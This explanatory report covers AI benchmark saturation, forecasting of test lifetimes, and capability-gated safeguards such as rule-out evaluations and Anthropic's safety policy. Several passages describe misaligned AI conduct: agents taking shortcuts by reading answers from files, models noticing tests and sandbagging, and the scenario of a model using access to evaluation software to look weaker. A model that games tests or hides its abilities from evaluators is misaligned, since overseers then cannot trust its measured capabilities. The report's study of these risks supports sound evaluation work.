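The saturation index cannot show how a test fell. A study of CORE-Bench gives better evidence, because its researchers went back to the benchmark after it was saturated and examined what the machines had done. CORE-Bench gives an AI agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. In the hard version, the agent has to install the software and get the code running without detailed instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7% on the hard version's 45 tasks, using the benchmark creators' harness.

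By June 2026 the best agents scored close to 100%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checked the agents' logs, using both language models and human readers, and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answer keys and tasks that were impossible to solve. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder. These problems would have been hard to find earlier, because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

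The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The top agent solved all 39, and several others scored 97.4%. Scores should have dropped sharply if most of the earlier success had come from flawed measurement and workarounds.

The agents' scores might still have come from preparation for this particular benchmark. Developers who repeatedly test on a fixed set of tasks can adjust prompts, time limits and tools to suit those tasks. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 tasks mostly from other fields, including physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on them. This is limited evidence of general progress, because the tasks had the same structure as the originals and a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%.

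Much of the improvement came from the harness. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the benchmark's own harness and 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding-agent tool. The older GPT-5 reached 84.6% with Codex CLI. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with the benchmark's own harness, so the result depended on the combination of model and harness. Better general-purpose software can therefore make a test fall even if the model stays the same.

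Nadgir and colleagues also argue against discarding a benchmark as soon as its top scores converge, because equal scores can hide practical differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and a GPT-5.4 agent both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average but stated an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence also distinguished successes from failures little or no better than chance, so a user could not rely on it to decide which answers to check.

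The team then measured whether an agent helps people with the same kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts alone and 25 with an agent. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long. Five solo attempts and no assisted ones hit the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. The sample was small and the researchers were their own subjects, but the experiment measured whether the agent helped people, which the accuracy score did not. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

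## How to measure and forecast a test's shelf life

How long a test lasted depends on the start date, end date and rules you choose. Turing published his game in 1950, Loebner held the first contest in 1991, and the contest adopted the three-party form in 2004. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of that form in 2025, so the Turing test lasted 75, 34 or 21 years, depending on the start date. No machine has yet passed under the rules of Kurzweil's bet, which require two-hour interviews.

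Even a test with an exact launch date and written scoring rules has several possible lifetimes. ARC-AGI-3 lasted 161 days if a score of 99.95% counts as matching people. If only 100% counts, it lasted 237 days, until ARC Prize recorded that score for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. With the standard harness, no model had matched people by 5 December, day 255.

### Eight tests under one rule

In the table, a test's shelf life runs from its first use or public release until the best machine reaches the test's stated human baseline. A case is censored if observation stopped before then, so only a minimum shelf life is known.

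| Test | Human baseline | Start | Machine reached baseline | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes, three parties | Judges choose the machine half the time | 1991 | 2025 | 34 years |
| Winograd schemas | 95% | 2011 | Not by 2022 | Over 11 years (censored) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97–98%, from two people | November 2019 | By 9 June 2026 | At most 79 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66%, the average participant | 24 March 2025 | By 9 June 2026 | At most 14.5 months |
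| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's harness | Median moves of people who finished a level | 25 March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 161 days |
| Anthropic take-home, version 1 | Best result in four hours | Early 2024 | Not by May 2025 | Over 15 months (censored) |
| Anthropic take-home, version 2 | Best result in two hours | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic take-home, version 3 | Best result by an applicant | Around the end of 2025 | Not by January 2026 | Over 1 month (censored) |

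Several entries are debatable. The Winograd challenge counts as censored under the rule because machines still scored slightly below the human 95% in 2022, when Kocijan and colleagues' history ends. Most accounts date the challenge's end to 2019, and today's models would very probably pass. The third take-home is censored after about a month because there are no later published results.

The lifetimes of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are upper limits, because ARC Prize's list of results starts in June 2026 and its earliest entry, Claude Fable 5, had already passed both baselines. The Decoder called both tests effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, so ARC-AGI-2 may have lasted less than a year. However, ARC-AGI-2 was still unbeaten 621 days after its launch if the baseline is the 100% that the human participants reached together.

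Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit the table because it never had the capability gap of a human-only test. Its expert-level questions come from many disciplines, and an ordinary person would fail most of them. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic announced 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The tools make the two scores not quite comparable, but a rise of 66 points in under two years shows that machines can also improve quickly on a test most people would fail. Even if the exam is soon saturated, as it may be, it can't be counted as defeated until someone states a human baseline for it.

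### Estimating survival

Averaging only the tests that machines have beaten would make tests look shorter-lived than they are, since the longest-lasting ones may not have fallen yet. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, avoids this by counting each censored case for as long as somebody observed it. The estimate starts at 100% and changes only when a test falls:

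new share surviving = old share × (1 − defeats ÷ tests still under observation)

Here are the steps for the eight tests, treating the upper limits as exact.

| Age in months | Tests under observation | What happens | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Observation of take-home 3 stops | 100% |
| 5.3 | 7 | ARC-AGI-3 falls | 6/7 = 86% |
| 6 | 6 | Take-home 2 falls | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
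| 14.5 | 5 | ARC-AGI-2 falls | 71% × 4/5 = 57% |
| 15 | 4 | Anthropic withdraws take-home 1 | 57% |
| 79 | 3 | ARC-AGI-1 falls | 57% × 2/3 = 38% |
| 132 | 2 | The Winograd record stops | 38% |
| 408 | 1 | The Turing test falls | 0% |

The estimate first drops below half at 79 months, so the median shelf life is about six and a half years. The median of the five beaten tests alone is 14.5 months.

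That difference depends almost entirely on one entry, the first take-home. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had outscored more than half of the applicants on it by May 2025. If the baseline were a typical applicant instead of the best one, the test would count as beaten at 15 months. The surviving share would then drop to 43% at that point, and the median would fall from 79 months to 15. The sample is also small. Only seven tests were observed for long enough, and four of them outlasted 14.5 months, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 18% to 90%.

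### Why the estimate misleads

More cases would narrow that range but wouldn't remove the bias in how people choose them. If machines beat 50 out of 100 tests within five years, a writer who remembers all 50 but only 10 of the others would conclude that machines beat 83% of tests in that time. The eight tests above are famous, so they probably share this bias.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Kaplan–Meier assumes that a test that drops out of observation would have lasted about as long as the tests that remain. But Hume withdrew the first take-home because Claude Opus 4 had beaten almost everyone, and researchers lost interest in Winograd schemas when machines were close to passing. Both tests were probably near their end, but the method treats them like the tests that remain.

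The eight tests are also not independent observations, because they fall into four families, two of which contain only one test. Chollet built ARC-AGI-1, the foundation he later co-founded made its two successors, and Hume designed all three take-homes. In both series, each later version came out when models were beating the previous one, and the models available at the time failed the new version. A single model can also end several tests, as Claude Fable 5 may have done.

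The most serious problem is that later tests face stronger models. In order of release, the three ARC tests lasted at most 79 months, at most 14.5 months and just over 5 months. Kaplan–Meier compares tests by age, so it matches ARC-AGI-1's first year, when the programs attempting it dated from 2020, with ARC-AGI-3's first months, when GPT-6 came out.

Counting by calendar date instead changes the estimate. Before 2024, the tests in the table had been under observation for a total of about 47 years, and no machine had reached a baseline. From January 2024 on, there were five defeats in about 86 months of total observation. That is a hazard rate of 5.8% a month, which gives a test a 49% chance of lasting a year. With only five defeats, the one-year survival chance could be anywhere from about 17% to 80%, and the 2024 dividing line was chosen with the results already known. Even so, the recent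 rate is a better guide to a new test's prospects than the 79-month median.

### Forecasting from age alone

The simplest forecast uses nothing except how long a test has stood. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule in 1993 for things whose lifespan nobody knows. Suppose an observer comes across a test at a random moment in its life. There is an even chance that this moment lies in the first half, in which case the test has more time ahead of it than behind it. A test that has stood for time t therefore has an even chance of standing for another t. More generally:

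chance of lasting at least another x = t ÷ (t + x)

ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness had stood for 255 days by 5 December, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 255 days. The 95% interval for its remaining life runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age, or from about a week to 27 years. That range is too wide to plan around, because a test's age is weak evidence of how much longer it will last.

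Gott's rule implies that the hazard rate falls as a test gets older, so a ten-year-old test is about a tenth as likely to fall next month as a one-year-old one. This makes some sense, because easy tests fall early and the survivors tend to be harder. But models improve while the test stays the same, which raises the hazard rate. ARC-AGI-1 was 61 months old when o3's score jumped in December 2024. The rule would have given it a 77% chance of lasting at least another 18 months, but by the end of that time machines had matched the two people who took it.

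One miss at those odds is weak evidence against the rule. A better objection is that people rarely ask about a test at a random moment. They ask when it has just appeared or when a model has just made a jump, and a jump suggests that the test has less time left than the rule implies.

### Forecasting from similar tests

A forecaster can instead look at a reference class, a set of comparable tests whose outcomes are known. Four tests in the table started in 2024 or later and either were observed for at least a year or fell sooner. ARC-AGI-3 and the second take-home fell within a year, the first take-home did not, and it is unclear whether ARC-AGI-2 did.

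Laplace's rule of succession turns such counts into a probability without giving 0% or 100% on the basis of a few cases. If k of n similar tests fell within a year, the rule gives the next one a (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of doing the same. That is 50% for two of four and 67% for three of four. Using only the two ARC tests gives 50% or 75%, again depending on when ARC-AGI-2 fell.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and there is no neutral way to choose one. Puzzles written to be hard for the models of their time probably belong together, while a hiring test that happened to be too hard for machines may belong with coding benchmarks. A reference class also doesn't account for the progress models have already made on the test in question.

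### Forecasting from a capability trend

If we can measure a test's difficulty on a scale, and we know how fast models advance along that scale, we can calculate how long they will take to pass the test. The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calling METR's scale "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

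METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. To measure length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model takes, since it usually works several times faster than a person.

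GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks near that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If horizons double at a steady rate, the time until models reach a given task length is

time left = doubling time × log₂(required task length ÷ present task length)

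Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours in November 2026 and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Take a test that would occupy a skilled person for 160 hours, or four working weeks:

1. The required length is 160 ÷ 27 = 5.93 times the present one.
2. That is log₂(5.93) = 2.57 doublings.
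3. At 3.6 months each, they take 9.2 months, which leads to late August 2027.

With a doubling time of seven months, roughly the long-run pace before 2025, the same increase takes 18 months and leads to May 2028. Making the test twice as long, 320 hours, adds just one doubling, or 3.6 months at the current pace, so the choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the forecast.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

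A forecast holds only if the pace of progress stays the same, and that pace has already changed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three measures, including METR's, with models that reason at length improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, scores models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, a format developers have not focused on in recent training.

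Changes in pace affect forecasts for distant thresholds the most. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 160-hour forecast would fall only from 9.2 months to 8.5.

The horizons are less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The forecast for the 160-hour test would then be 4.9 or 13.6 months instead of 9.2. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47% and would make the forecast date one to two months earlier.

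The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, this shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 for the same models.

METR's task set also saturates like any other benchmark. METR's *Progress Report* (2026, covering December to February) described the expanded set as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. By May, METR was warning that the set's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

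The formula treats every doubling of task length as an equally large step, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this is wrong for part of the scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling, which supports using the formula there. But the steps from 27 to 160 hours lie beyond nearly all the tasks Fithian analysed.

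A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. A comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability as 25 minutes, about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio held today, models would take about 18 months to reach 160 hours at 80% reliability, twice as long as they would take to reach it at 50%.

Finally, the test has to resemble METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers a program can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in a November study, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored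 philosophical arguments less well than people did.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam projects a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of September (its closeness to METR's 27 hours at 50% is a coincidence). That is 133 times his central estimate of 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. The ratio falls to 33 when the same models are compared on both sides, which is a fairer method.

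Naam discusses the objection that part of the gap may come from tasks no one could have completed, but it is hard to explain all of a gap this large that way. To get from 12 minutes to 160 hours, the models' horizon would have to double almost ten times, which would take nearly three years at METR's pace. Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work is growing far more slowly than projected.

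All these horizons describe public models, because METR publishes a measurement only after a model is released. If a developer's unreleased models are three months ahead, the forecast is three months shorter for those models.

### The three methods on a test that has since fallen

ARC-AGI-3 allows a comparison of the three methods, because its outcome is known. GPT-5.6 raised the best score to 7.78% on 9 July 2026, 106 days after the test's launch.

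Gott's rule would have given the new test an even chance of falling by 23 October. The reference class at the time was ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If the new test had lasted as long as the upper limit for ARC-AGI-2, it would have fallen in June 2027.

The trend in the score gives different forecasts depending on how it is extrapolated. The best score had risen from 0.37% to 7.78%, which is 4.4 doublings at 24 days each. At that rate, another 3.7 doublings would have brought it to 100% on 6 October. But a score cannot keep doubling as it approaches its ceiling, so statisticians often extrapolate the log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), instead. If the log-odds keep rising at their past rate, the score reaches 99% in early March 2027.

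OpenAI's GPT-6 matched people on 2 September, before any of these dates. But with the standard harness, models had not matched people by December. If only results with that harness count, the October dates were too early, and the two forecasts for 2027 could still prove right. Both how long the test lasted and which method did best therefore depend on the harness.

### How past forecasts turned out

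People have forecast benchmark scores for years, often with money at stake, so we can compare past forecasts with actual scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question on the site Hypermind. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

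The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had created. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. A separate group with a strong record, which he paid about $2,500, had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 68%.

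Google published its model Minerva's 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the forecast would have looked much better, although AI progress would have been the same.

The second year's results were more mixed. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. This time he had registered his own forecast, and the result fell at its 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress. On MMLU the result fell at his 66th percentile, while the Hypermind forecasters again missed by a wide margin. A model that could run code later scored 84.3% on MATH, but the forecasting question excluded calculators.

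The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting general questions. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Machines passed 55% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in a later round, after many had learned about Minerva, but probably not by enough.

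Steinhardt checked this against the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users had an extra year of information. Superforecasters had given scores on MATH and MMLU a 5% chance of exceeding certain levels. Metaculus users put the chances of exceeding those levels at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the levels that AI experts had given a 5% chance of being exceeded, the Metaculus figures were 15% and 30%. Both groups had been overconfident and had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so.

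More recent forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. RE-Bench, which appears in the table, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems on which experts' solutions score 1.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
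| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores make the task look harder than it was for some participants, because OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open. Those results raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The participants also followed AI closely and mostly expected fast progress, which gave them an advantage in a year when progress was fast.

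Participants' forecasts missed on Cybench because many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Any forecast of a public score depends on both what models can do and what companies choose to report.

Forecasters seem to have done worst when the score was near zero and few people had tried the benchmark. Only a couple of models had published results on MATH when Hypermind's forecasters considered it. A reader of Steinhardt's results proposed using earlier benchmarks as a reference class, and cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. New human-only tests nearly always start with few attempts and scores near zero, since their designers choose tasks on which models score almost nothing. Forecasts of their shelf life should therefore leave plenty of room for a sudden rise in scores.

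### Progress expected too soon

Some forecasts were too high. In the 2021 contest, the forecast for June 2022 was 70.4% on a benchmark of how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to mislead them, but scores rose more slowly than that. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell seven points short of the forecast for 2025, partly because participants expected their rapid climb to continue almost to the ceiling.

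AI 2027, an influential scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated progress on this benchmark. A commenter in the thread by tdo noted that the scenario's trend required 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

Horizons also fell short of the fastest expectations. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. METR's estimates passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six months later than in the fast scenario. But a forecast based on the old seven-month doubling time would have been too slow by a wider margin. Starting from about one hour in March 2025, it would have predicted a 27-hour horizon in December 2027,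 and METR measured one 13 months earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, may have made both kinds of error within two months. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double its predecessor's, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

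Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of 27 hours in November, which is close to the January forecast and far below the March one. At the doubling time they reported, it would reach about 34 hours by the end of December. The comparison is loose because Cotra's revised guess concerned tasks like those in METR's older set, while the November figure comes from a new and harder set. The older set can't be used to check the guess because its measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours.

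## Safeguards that rest on what a model cannot do

When models beat ARC-AGI-3 sooner than the forecasts implied, researchers lost a way of comparing them. A capability-gated safeguard works only while an AI system cannot do a particular thing. A company or government that relies on one can lose its protection just as quickly, and may not notice at first.

### Gates, rule-out evaluations and arguments from inability

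CAPTCHAs and survey attention checks are meant to keep out bots run by outsiders. A website's owner has no control over the models attackers use, so these tests weaken as soon as one of those models can pass them.

AI developers also apply capability gates to their own models. A rule-out evaluation tests a model for a dangerous skill. If the model fails, the developer takes this as evidence that it lacks the skill and needs only lighter protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who used the stronger Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%.

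Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as the threshold for stronger protections, such as software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen. Neither model reached it. But after this and other tests, the company was no longer comfortable ruling out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and it applied them. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter protections, which are adequate only if the tests accurately measured what it cannot do.

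A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a given setting. One way to build it is to argue that the system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a template for such "inability" arguments. AISI says the template explains how to write the part of a safety case showing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues in the same way that Claude Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the tests of its own goals and behaviour, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

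When a model passes a rule-out evaluation, the developer loses a reason to think it safe, but no harm has happened yet and the developer can still add protections. It is more dangerous to clear a model that has the skill but failed the test.

### Why a failed test is weak proof of inability

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers have not found a way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound.

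How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable model would fail anyway. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the dangerous skill, and m the chance that the test misses the skill when it is there. If a model without the skill always fails, then

chance that a model has the skill, given that it failed = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the chance before testing that the model has the skill, is 20%. If the model fails a thorough test that misses the skill 5% of the time, the chance falls to 1.2%. With a careless test that misses it 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%, so the developer learns very little from the failure.

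Evaluations can miss most of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI reports that standard evaluations cap how much computation an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

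A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may deliberately do badly, which they call sandbagging. Current agents seem able to notice. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in an isolated test environment that worked out the organization's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. A model that can identify its testers has the information it would need to change its behaviour, though this case does not show that the agent would have done so.

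Developers can counter sandbagging by training the model directly on the dangerous task, which should bring out an ability it was hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. It cannot work for an attack that no person has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

They also distinguish between misuse by people and harm by a system acting on its own. For misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers often have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, as long as nobody steals the model. For a system with aims of its own, testers would have to be better at drawing out its abilities than the system is at using them.

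### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries that this ability could make AI progress too fast for anyone to assess the risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, gives the results of its autonomy tests. Most figures in the table are the best of many attempts.

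| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems that need over an hour's work | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 on average |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Forecasting a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
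| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.8% of complex ones |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6 | 0.612 |

The software problems belong to an earlier checkpoint in the policy. Anthropic had designed the other tests so that a poor score would show that a model had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. A good score does not show that a model has crossed it, because a researcher also has to manage vague tasks that last for weeks. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, they could no longer show whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called them saturated and planned to discontinue many of them.

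Anthropic then based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of work on its harness and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of those five had given other answers that fitted poorly with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, which reduced the final count from 5 of 16 to 0.

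Even at face value, that count is weak evidence. If nobody in a random sample of 16 holds a view, up to 17% of the whole staff could still hold it, at the 95% confidence level. The staff also reported productivity gains from the model of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so their experiences of it differed widely.

Anthropic acknowledged that its rule-out was more tenuous for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model, placed the model in a "gray zone", and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. The low-level code test illustrates why. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell short of that speed-up with the standard harness and far exceeded it with the experimental one, so the result depended on which harness the testers had thought to try.

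The company also disclosed that, under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the software that ran its evaluations and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But a more capable model with such goals could use the same access to make itself look weaker than it is.

### What METR made of the evidence

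Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", citing the limits of Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating but finds that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

METR's most damaging criticism is that the survey's lowest answer option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have picked the same option. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" therefore cannot support the words "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

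The follow-up may also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, so anyone who had mistakenly chosen "unlikely" got no prompt to reconsider. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly recorded a no for one of the five, who never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. When METR (2026) announced the review, it expected Anthropic to correct this.

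Other criticisms apply to any survey of this type. METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level. The question was too narrow, because AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing researchers. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast while staff could still honestly answer no.

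METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had its own measurement of the model's time horizon, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. In a separate review of the risk that the model might sabotage work, METR (2026) had also drawn some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. The record of public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer cannot use such a record to decide whether to release a model, because it exists only after the release.

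The review was also slow compared with the pace of model development. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR noted its findings did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

### A smaller role for fixed thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it began in September 2023, it committed the company to introducing specified safeguards if a model reached a specified level of capability. Such a commitment needs a test that clearly shows whether a model has reached that level. When Anthropic introduced version 3 on 24 February 2026, it wrote that the levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026).

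The company's main example was biology. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. They do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with people could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an October 2024 revision had already replaced predefined tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. The company argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

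Version 3 still has thresholds, but crossing one now calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, instead of the fixed list of controls that earlier versions required. Anthropic recommends this approach to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it if competitors don't. The company cited ambiguous tests as one reason for the change, along with slow government action and safeguards that no single developer could put in place.

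The threshold for automated research also changed. In the July 2026 version, models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Replacing everyone is far harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, so a model in the "gray zone" of the old threshold can be well below the replacement condition in the new one. The speed condition covers METR's case of rapid progress without full automation. But a company would observe a doubling only after it had started, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms.

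In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern is reasonable, since eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

### The UK's cyber ranges

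Offensive hacking provides the clearest record of inability arguments ceasing to hold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber tests by February 2026, leaving the company without a way to track further progress. AISI had harder tests called cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, where an agent has to complete a whole chain of attacks from initial access onwards.

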